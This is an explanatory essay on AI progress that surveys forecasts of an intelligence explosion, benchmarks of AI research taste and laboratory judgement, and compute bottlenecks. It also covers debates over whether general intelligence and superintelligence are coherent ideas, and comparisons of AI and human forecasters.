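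Forecasters outside the group expected much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results of the panel's fourth survey, which covered AI research and development and ran in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

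The median forecast was wrong, but the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them. Some panellists' forecasts were far above the median, and a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

The panel's economic forecasts are better evidence of whether it expected an explosion. The median expert expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, or about 7% a year. The median expert also gave only a 5% chance that three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027. These forecasts imply steady growth, with companies still needing their staff. FRI did not report a forecast of when AI would automate AI research, so the comparison with Lifland and colleagues is indirect.

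### Can AI judge what to try next?

Besides writing code, researchers have to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They call skill at these judgments "research taste". It is difficult to score because a good choice may take months to produce results, and nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model chooses experiments. It used eight new problems in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested acted as the researcher and described an experiment, then a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The agent was the same in every run, so the tested model's own coding ability made no difference. Each run could use one H100 chip for 40 hours.

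For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and gave them the same coding agent and computing budget. They paid the experts to read up on the field beforehand and used the best attempt on each problem as the human standard. A model that needed 20 hours of computing to match a score that took the expert 40 counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

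The quality of the models' final results showed no such acceleration, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be true because the last improvements to a solution usually take the most computing, so a model that is only a little better than an expert can reach the expert's final score much sooner. Quoting only the three-month doubling makes the models' progress sound more dramatic than the improvement in their results.

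Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' solutions for new ideas. Most of the better ones combined published techniques, a few changed a technique, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. That fits Byrnes's view that models combine ideas well but struggle to build new ones. However, none of the experts' solutions contained a new component either. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough to show whether people have an ability that models lack.

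The tasks were also unusually well defined, with quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them from Claude Opus 5.0, its efficiency fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had not worked with the scoring method hidden.

Other tests suggest that choosing the problem is harder for AI than choosing the experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI proposals matched the broad directions of the papers researchers went on to publish, but not their concrete approaches. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers,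 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to ask better questions.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that a few people could choose the problems and leave the rest to AI. This would speed up research, but how fast those people worked would then limit progress. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the strength of the feedback depends on the weaker of two factors, the growth in effective computing power and the rate at which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Chan and colleagues think fast enough automation could overcome this limit, but they say nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult.

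### Would experiments run short of compute?

Millions of AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. Economists describe the problem with a formula for research effort:

$$E = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $L$ is research labour and $K$ is compute for experiments, both set to 1 today, and $\rho$ measures how easily one can replace the other. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ approaches zero as $L$ grows, so effort can never exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses a value of −0.2, which limits the speed-up to about 30 times even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. The table applies the formula to other values of $\rho$, with compute held fixed.

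| $\rho$ | Largest possible speed-up | Labour needed to triple software progress |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | no limit | 9 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 12 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 42 times |
| −1 | 2 times | impossible |

If software at Anthropic is advancing two to three times as fast as before, $\rho$ cannot be as low as −1, but it could be −0.5. At that value, doubling the pace would take about six times the labour, well within the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, but tripling it would take far more than twelve times. A fourfold limit on the pace would end the explosion early, while a 32-fold limit would hardly constrain it, since a year of software progress would fit into less than two weeks.

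*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows why any fixed limit rules out an explosion in the strict sense. If labour can't replace compute, software can keep accelerating only if each advance makes the next one easier to find. But in that case human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. Their data don't settle whether labour can replace compute, which depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

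One reply is that researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. Another is that the ratio of researchers to chips has changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit. That is good evidence against a very negative $\rho$, but less convincing if experiments close to full size are the scarce resource. TasteVal supports a third reply, that better judgement makes each experiment worth more. *Research is exploration* objects that judgement comes from experiments and goes out of date as a field moves on, so good researchers need a steady supply of new results.

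### Waiting for the physical world

Some experiments are slow no matter how many chips a company has. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Developers could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or make training more efficient, but nobody knows how much either would help.

Laboratory science is slower still. AI software can improve without anyone growing cells or testing a drug, so slow experiments would limit what the improved software could do more than they would limit the improvement itself. Some critics think that AI improving itself inside a data centre would mainly get better at passing tests, and would need long experience of other work to become good at it. Epoch AI found a gap between AI's test scores and its performance at office work, which gives this view some support. People who expect an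 intelligence explosion can answer that AI research is digital and easy to measure, so AI could master that first and use it to learn other fields from less data. An explosion might then make AI extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics some time before it became as good at biology.

For now, AI is mediocre at choosing the next step in laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They usually interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. The criteria were based on what each laboratory had actually decided, so an agent with a better idea than the scientists could have lost marks.

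## Whether there is such a thing as general intelligence

If AI became brilliant at programming long before it was much use in a biology laboratory, people would argue about whether to call it generally intelligent. LeCun thinks nothing is generally intelligent, including people. In December 2025, on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he called general intelligence "complete BS". He said the term is supposed to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized.

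Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general". The Decoder reports that he agreed with LeCun that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that a system built like the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, and that he objects to the word "general". But he also uses his argument against general intelligence to recommend what researchers should build. If general systems are an illusion, companies that want one model to do everything are making a mistake.

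The word "general" had a modest meaning when researchers adopted it. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a group planning a book in 2001 wanted a new name for machines with wide abilities, because people were calling chess programs and spam filters "AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but hardly anyone had noticed. Legg's group wanted to distinguish these machines from programs that did one thing, and that distinction doesn't require people to be good at everything.

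Psychologists use the term in another sense. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate has largely ignored this work. LeCun's argument doesn't apply to *g*, because *g* compares people with one another, and they can differ in it even if they all play chess much worse than a machine.

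### What chess shows

LeCun said on the podcast that humans "suck" at chess. A player has to look ahead through a branching tree of possible moves, and human brains lack the speed and memory to search much of it. He often points out that a $30 gadget can beat you. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

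That is true, but it is about how well people do one task, whereas generality is about how many tasks they can take on. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist but is the more general of the two. In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used chess to make almost the opposite point. They wrote that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

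Hassabis replied to LeCun that it was amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. Chess is weak evidence that human intelligence is general, since people designed it to suit people. Science is much better evidence, because nobody designed physics to be easy for hunter-gatherers. LeCun could still reply that a list of human achievements can't include any that people are unable to think of. The 747 also took thousands of people, building on centuries of written work, so it is better evidence of what human societies can learn than of what a single brain can.

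### Universal intelligence

The "universal intelligence" that Hassabis mentioned comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is anything the agent can interact with that sends back observations and rewards. One of the paper's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than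 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 30-bit one about a billionth. $\Upsilon$ is the agent's score over all the environments in $E$.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will usually score higher.

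Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a practical test and described the task as "not straightforward". $K$ also depends on the programming language, though changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small, but every 10 bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

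People clearly fall far short of the highest possible score, and neither LeCun nor Hassabis thinks otherwise. Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say people have neither universal intelligence nor the general kind that Hassabis describes.

### No free lunch

LeCun's mathematical argument relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert first published in the 1990s. To see the main idea, suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and each has an output of 0 or 1, so there are four possible functions. A learner sees the output for A and has to guess the output for B.

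| Output for A | Output for B | Learner that guesses "same as A" | Learner that guesses "opposite of A" |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Both learners are right for two of the four functions, and so is one that always guesses 0. No rule can do better, because whatever value the learner sees at A, two functions still fit, and they have different values at B. Any guess is therefore right for one and wrong for the other.

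The same holds for larger problems. If all possible functions are equally likely, every learner does equally well, on average, on inputs it has not yet seen. As a result, Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, a scientist who always picks the method with the worst record in past tests will do as well, averaged over all functions, as one who always picks the method with the best record.

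LeCun concludes that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, so none can be completely general. This is correct if it covers all possible tasks, but nearly all of those are noise. With ten yes-or-no inputs there are $2^{1024}$ functions, more than $10^{308}$. Fewer than one in 500,000 of them can be computed by a program even 20 bits shorter than the full 1,024-bit table of answers. The rest have almost no pattern to learn. In a world drawn at random from such functions, past observations would not help predict the future. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years and is just as likely to be green tomorrow.

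The real world is full of patterns, and similar kinds occur in different parts of it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct answers over random ones, though the data had no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues argue that one learner with a preference for simple solutions can handle very different subjects, and note that transformers now do jobs that used to need separate, specialised programs.

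In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all methods of searching for the best option perform equally well on average. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling the inputs of any problem must produce another problem in the set. Problems of finding the highest point in a hilly landscape fail this condition, because shuffling the points would turn the hills into noise. Igel and Toussaint say the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

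Wolpert warns that knowing real problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible problems doesn't tell anyone which method to use, since a method works only if it suits the problems it is used on. Every successful learner is therefore specialized in the weak sense that it suits a world with certain kinds of pattern. If that is all LeCun means, he is right, but the specialty could still include every task anyone has ever cared about.

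### Turing machines

Hassabis's argument from computability is also weaker than it looks. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that follows a fixed list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. It is simple, but it can carry out any calculation an ordinary computer can. A system is Turing-complete if it could imitate any Turing machine, given unlimited time and memory. A patient person with a pencil and endless paper would be Turing-complete, and so would a 1980s home computer with an endless supply of disks.

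A mind can be Turing-complete and still play chess badly, because time limits what it can compute in practice. Perfect chess is computable, since a program could in principle try every possible line of play, but nobody could ever run that program to the end. A person who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need over 4,400 years to do the 140 billion operations that a 70-billion-parameter language model uses to produce one word.

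The argument has a second gap. Hassabis claimed that the brain's design could *learn* anything computable, but Turing-completeness alone doesn't establish that, because discovering a program from experience is much harder than following one that somebody supplies. He also described today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. If that were enough for general intelligence in the sense that matters, these models would already be AGI, but a month later he called current systems "nowhere near" it.

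Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, their finite memory, time and attention let them represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. That must be right by count, but almost all the functions people can't represent are patternless ones that no one has a reason to learn. Much of the dispute is about whether a measure of generality should count every possible task equally. If it leaves out the patternless ones, Hassabis has the stronger case, because people learn far more than evolution prepared them for.

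### A replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, that AI can be extremely useful without being general, that nobody agrees on what AGI means, and that existing definitions are inadequate. They argue that the field should aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), which they think favours world models and learning from unlabelled data.

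They sort definitions along two axes. One is whether the AI must be able to do tasks straight away or only to learn them. The other is scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. They then set three tests for a good definition. It must be feasible (achievable at least in theory), consistent (general if it claims to be), and assessable (with a clear way to measure progress).

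They argue that universal intelligence is infeasible, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem and partly because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. Legg and Hutter had already answered the first point by noting that the theorem assumes all environments are weighted equally, whereas their measure weights them unequally. The unequal weights also weaken the second point, because they shrink so quickly that all but a finite number of environments together count for almost nothing.

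Goldfeder and colleagues reject definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, because they think it contradictory to call the human range "general". This is mostly an objection to the name. They anticipate that criticism and respond that words matter when a field is choosing its goal. They are less careful with OpenAI's definition. They list it twice in their table of failures, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess, and the first time they credit it to researchers at Google DeepMind.

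SAI is a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can learn useful tasks they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Their own three tests can also be applied to SAI.

They think SAI is feasible because it has to learn tasks rather than perform them all from the start. But the no-free-lunch theorem they cite also applies to learning, so requiring a system to learn everything would raise the same problem. Limiting SAI to tasks people can do or would find useful makes it more feasible, but several of the definitions they reject have much the same limit. The word "exceed" is a smaller problem, which changing it to "match or exceed" would solve. No machine can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

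Dropping the word "general" makes SAI more consistent, but its scope still varies. The abstract
covers anything *important* that people can do, while the formal definition covers any task. The paper also argues that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, although an SAI would have to be capable of learning both. SAI's defenders could say that copies of one adaptable system would each specialize, as people do. That is sensible, and close to both the learner Sutskever wants to build and what many people already mean by AGI.

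SAI does best on assessment, since a tester can time how long a system takes to learn something. But the tester still has to choose the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined which tasks outside the human range have "utility". Speed also depends on what the system already knows. If it has practised a million games of chess, it will pick up a variant of chess quickly, and timing it won't show whether it learns fast or was just well prepared.

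### One model, several verdicts

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, addressed that last problem in 2019. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", taking account of what a system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differed from the old. By this definition, if two systems end up equally skilled, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is more intelligent. Chollet's definition is more precise than that of Goldfeder and colleagues, who say theirs is most similar to his but object to his use of "general" and to measuring progress against people.

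ARC-AGI 3 puts part of Chollet's idea into practice by counting the actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this count shows how much experience of the game a model required, which a simple pass mark would not show. Scores have risen very quickly. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, the blogger ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Unlike Chollet's definition, the test doesn't count any practice a model had with similar games during training.

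In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues instead set the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people and gave equal weight to ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that, because the total is a plain average, a model could score 90% while remembering nothing from one day to the next. The definition requires 100%, so such a model still wouldn't count as AGI.

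OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about results, so a system that learns poorly could meet it through huge amounts of practice. It also leaves open how to count "most" work and how reliable an autonomous system has to be. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if it only has to succeed 50% of the time, but for only about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. When OpenAI launched that model in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", but *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that the company did not formally declare that it had built AGI. According to Huxiu, when Brockman was asked whether this was an announcement, he called AGI more of a spiritual concept.

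Whether Claude Fable 5.2 counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim, based on a looser standard, that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The table compares these standards with the others.

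| Definition | Requirement | Does Claude Fable 5.2 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim examined by Aguilera Briones | Beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Chollet's, as far as ARC-AGI 3 tests it | Learns new games about as efficiently as people | Very nearly |
| Mollick | Equals most experts at most intellectual computer tasks | Almost |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on all ten abilities | Probably not, because of long-term memory |
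| OpenAI | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No |
| SAI | Can learn to beat people at any task | No |

The entry for Hendrycks and colleagues is a judgement, since they scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model might earn some marks for memory by saving notes, but a single weak ability is enough to keep it below 100%. Epoch AI's trial of office work is strong evidence that the model does not meet OpenAI's definition, because it did not reach the staff standard on any task. The model also does no physical work by itself.

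Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim held only if performance was the standard. It failed under Chollet's approach because the best competition entry on the ARC test of the time had scored only 24%. Within a year, that verdict has become the hardest to defend. One person's standard can also change. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, has said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but he thinks they still can't learn from experience.

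## Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

Experts disagree about what it would mean for a machine to be far more intelligent than any person, just as they disagree about whether Claude Fable 5.2 is AGI. Some think the idea of superintelligence is confused. Others think it makes sense but describes something that could never exist, or that would matter less than people expect.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a slightly weaker definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

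Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, he wrote, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is fast and also thinks better than a human mind. The usual comparison is between people and other animals, since more time would not help a chimpanzee do algebra.

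The quality form is the hardest to define, but the other two are fairly clear. A thousand copies of an excellent researcher, each working 100 times as fast, would do 100,000 years of one person's work every year, apart from experiments that can't be hurried. Such a system may be impossible to build, but the description is coherent. So the charge of incoherence applies mainly to the claim that one mind could be better than another in general.

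### Many abilities and no single scale

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, made that charge in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept". A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do. LeCun similarly describes intelligence as a collection of skills together with an ability to learn new ones, and says that nobody can rank two such collections.

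There is no single scale of intelligence, but we don't need one to compare two systems if one is better at everything. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Laboratory work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best people | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| System A | 90 | 95 | 85 |
| System B | 99 | 99 | 40 |

System A outranks the best people under any weighting of the abilities. Stretching or squeezing the scale for laboratory work wouldn't change this result, because it depends only on who scores highest in each column.

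System B has no such ranking. If laboratory work has weight $w$ and the other two abilities share the rest, B's average is $99(1-w) + 40w$, which is above 70 only if $w$ is less than about 0.49. A chemist and a programmer could therefore disagree about B without either making a mistake. Likewise, neither A nor B outranks the other.

Mixed profiles are also to be expected if abilities are unrelated. If two minds are evenly matched on each of ten unrelated abilities, the chance that one beats the other on all ten is $2 \times 2^{-10}$, or about one in 500, since either mind could be the winner. Kelly is therefore right about most pairs of minds, such as a squirrel and a person. But superintelligence is by definition an extreme case, and abilities are often related, as the factor *g* reflects in people.

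Different mixes of abilities can still be ranked once someone specifies a goal. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a satirical story, a chess player called Mr. Humman puts himself in the same tier as the town champion because he knows one opening well and considers the champion merely an all-rounder. Chess takes many skills, but the two men could settle the matter by playing. Designing a drug and running a company also require different mixes of abilities, but employers manage to compare candidates without a theory of intelligence.

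Bostrom's words "virtually all" and "of interest" leave room for argument about borderline cases. Today's best models are closer to System B, with excellent results in mathematics and much weaker ones in office work. The question of whether they are "smarter than people" overall has no good answer, as Kelly would say, but it would have one for a system like System A.

### Tools, culture and numbers

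François Chollet raised a different objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that a mind's abilities depend on its body, surroundings and culture. A child who grows up without human contact does not become a capable adult, however good their brain, and most people with exceptionally high IQs lead ordinary lives. Much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He concluded that a better brain would achieve little on its own, and that AI therefore could not improve itself explosively.

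This is a strong argument against a superintelligence that develops in isolation, but companies don't build or use AI that way. Models learn from much of what people have written, agents run software and search the internet, and a company can run many copies at once. Chollet's point matters more for measurement, because a score reflects both the model and the software around it, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI 3 showed.

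The fair comparison is then between AI with its tools and people with theirs. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that people's tools include AI, so better AI can improve both sides. But if people may consult the system they are competing with, they can copy its answers and do no worse than it does, unless they wrongly overrule it. By that standard, no machine could ever be superhuman. The comparison is useful for thinking about who stays in charge, but it can't show that AI's own abilities have a limit.

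Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project argue that many narrow systems could act together as one. This also weakens the argument that specialised systems can't add up to a superintelligence. Suppose three systems each score 99 in a different column of the table and 40 in the other two. None of them outranks the best people, but if a fourth program sends every job to the right specialist, the group scores 99 in all three columns. The group would then meet Bostrom's definition even if LeCun is right that every system has to specialise.

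The difficult part is the fourth program, which has to divide up problems and recognise good answers, and many problems need several abilities at once. Adding more systems isn't enough. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, a team of all 274 AI bots did much worse than a team of the best ten. However, those teams only pooled their members' forecasts, which is a much cruder way to cooperate than dividing up the work.

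### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They mainly object that the word "intelligence" mixes up capability (how well a system does tasks) with power (how much it can change the world around it). A system that gives perfect medical advice changes nothing until somebody follows it. Modern people are far more powerful than their ancestors of 20,000 years ago, though their brains are nearly the same.

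*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, identifies the step from capability to power as their main disagreement. Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in checking what AI does. Lifland thought that role would be brief because AI would soon be better at the checking too. People could hand over the work willingly, without a struggle.

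Capability can also earn money. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a claim by the founder of an AI forecasting company that its system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If that is true, skill at one task brought in resources very quickly. But the money went to the account's owners, and the winnings depended on other people being willing to bet. Capability and power are different, but that does not show that a capable system will remain without power.

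Their other argument is that on some tasks no intelligence can do much better than the best people already do. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that even unlimited thinking ability would not bring unlimited skill, because some things, including the behaviour of a human brain, are too hard to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors keep doubling, so measuring the starting point ten times as precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 3.3 doubling periods ($\log_2 10$).

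How far it is possible to surpass people varies greatly by task. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* contrasts multiplication, where computers are vastly ahead, with chess, where their lead is large but less extreme because human brains are reasonably good at judging positions. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks leave AI room to "blow past human performance" even as much as it does in chess, and they named two tasks where they expected it not to.

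### The forecasting prediction

They predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, least of all when those people work in teams and have some simple software to help them. They reasoned that enormous computation gives a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting, where a trained team with simple tools can already come close to the best possible accuracy.

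Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the best possible estimate from the available information is $q$ and a forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Skill can reduce only the second part. If $q$ is 0.7, a perfect forecaster averages a score of 0.21, and one who says 0.6 averages 0.22. A real difference in skill is easy to miss near the ceiling, because telling these two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence would take about 340 such questions.

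The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI notes that models therefore can't have seen the answers in training. In an earlier update, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. On questions from prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no named system had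 done before.

The institute itself said the results fit parity better than outperformance. The superforecasters had also made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on statistical adjustments to account for the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection matters here because the prediction was about teams.

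It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown. Dominus (2026) found that none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants reliably beat those prices, after allowing for the number of comparisons. That includes the superforecasters' median and Cassi's system. An entrant that copied the price would have done about as well as either, so a high rank on these questions is weak evidence of judgement.

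The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting tournament open to people and bots. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer cup's interim standings on August 20, 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had said a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, though he compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

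Metaculus's separate FutureEval contest matches the terms of the prediction most closely, because a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is $100 \ln(p_b/p_h)$, where $p_b$ and $p_h$ are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. The table uses the averages Wilson reports, and its last column converts them into typical differences in probability.

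| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

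These results do not meet the conditions under which the prediction would fail. Bots have caught up with trained teams but have not meaningfully outperformed them, and the questions covered much more than geopolitics. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply that describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be, is premature about forecasting. The results also do not confirm that people are near the ceiling, because a bot team about to overtake the professionals would look the same this year as one about to level off.

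Results from other fields don't settle it either. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) found that an AI system beat analysts' estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50. But forecasting earnings is different from forecasting geopolitics, and companies do slightly better than analysts expect so often that adding a little to each estimate might win most of the time. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts who spoke to Alexander (2026) thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash.

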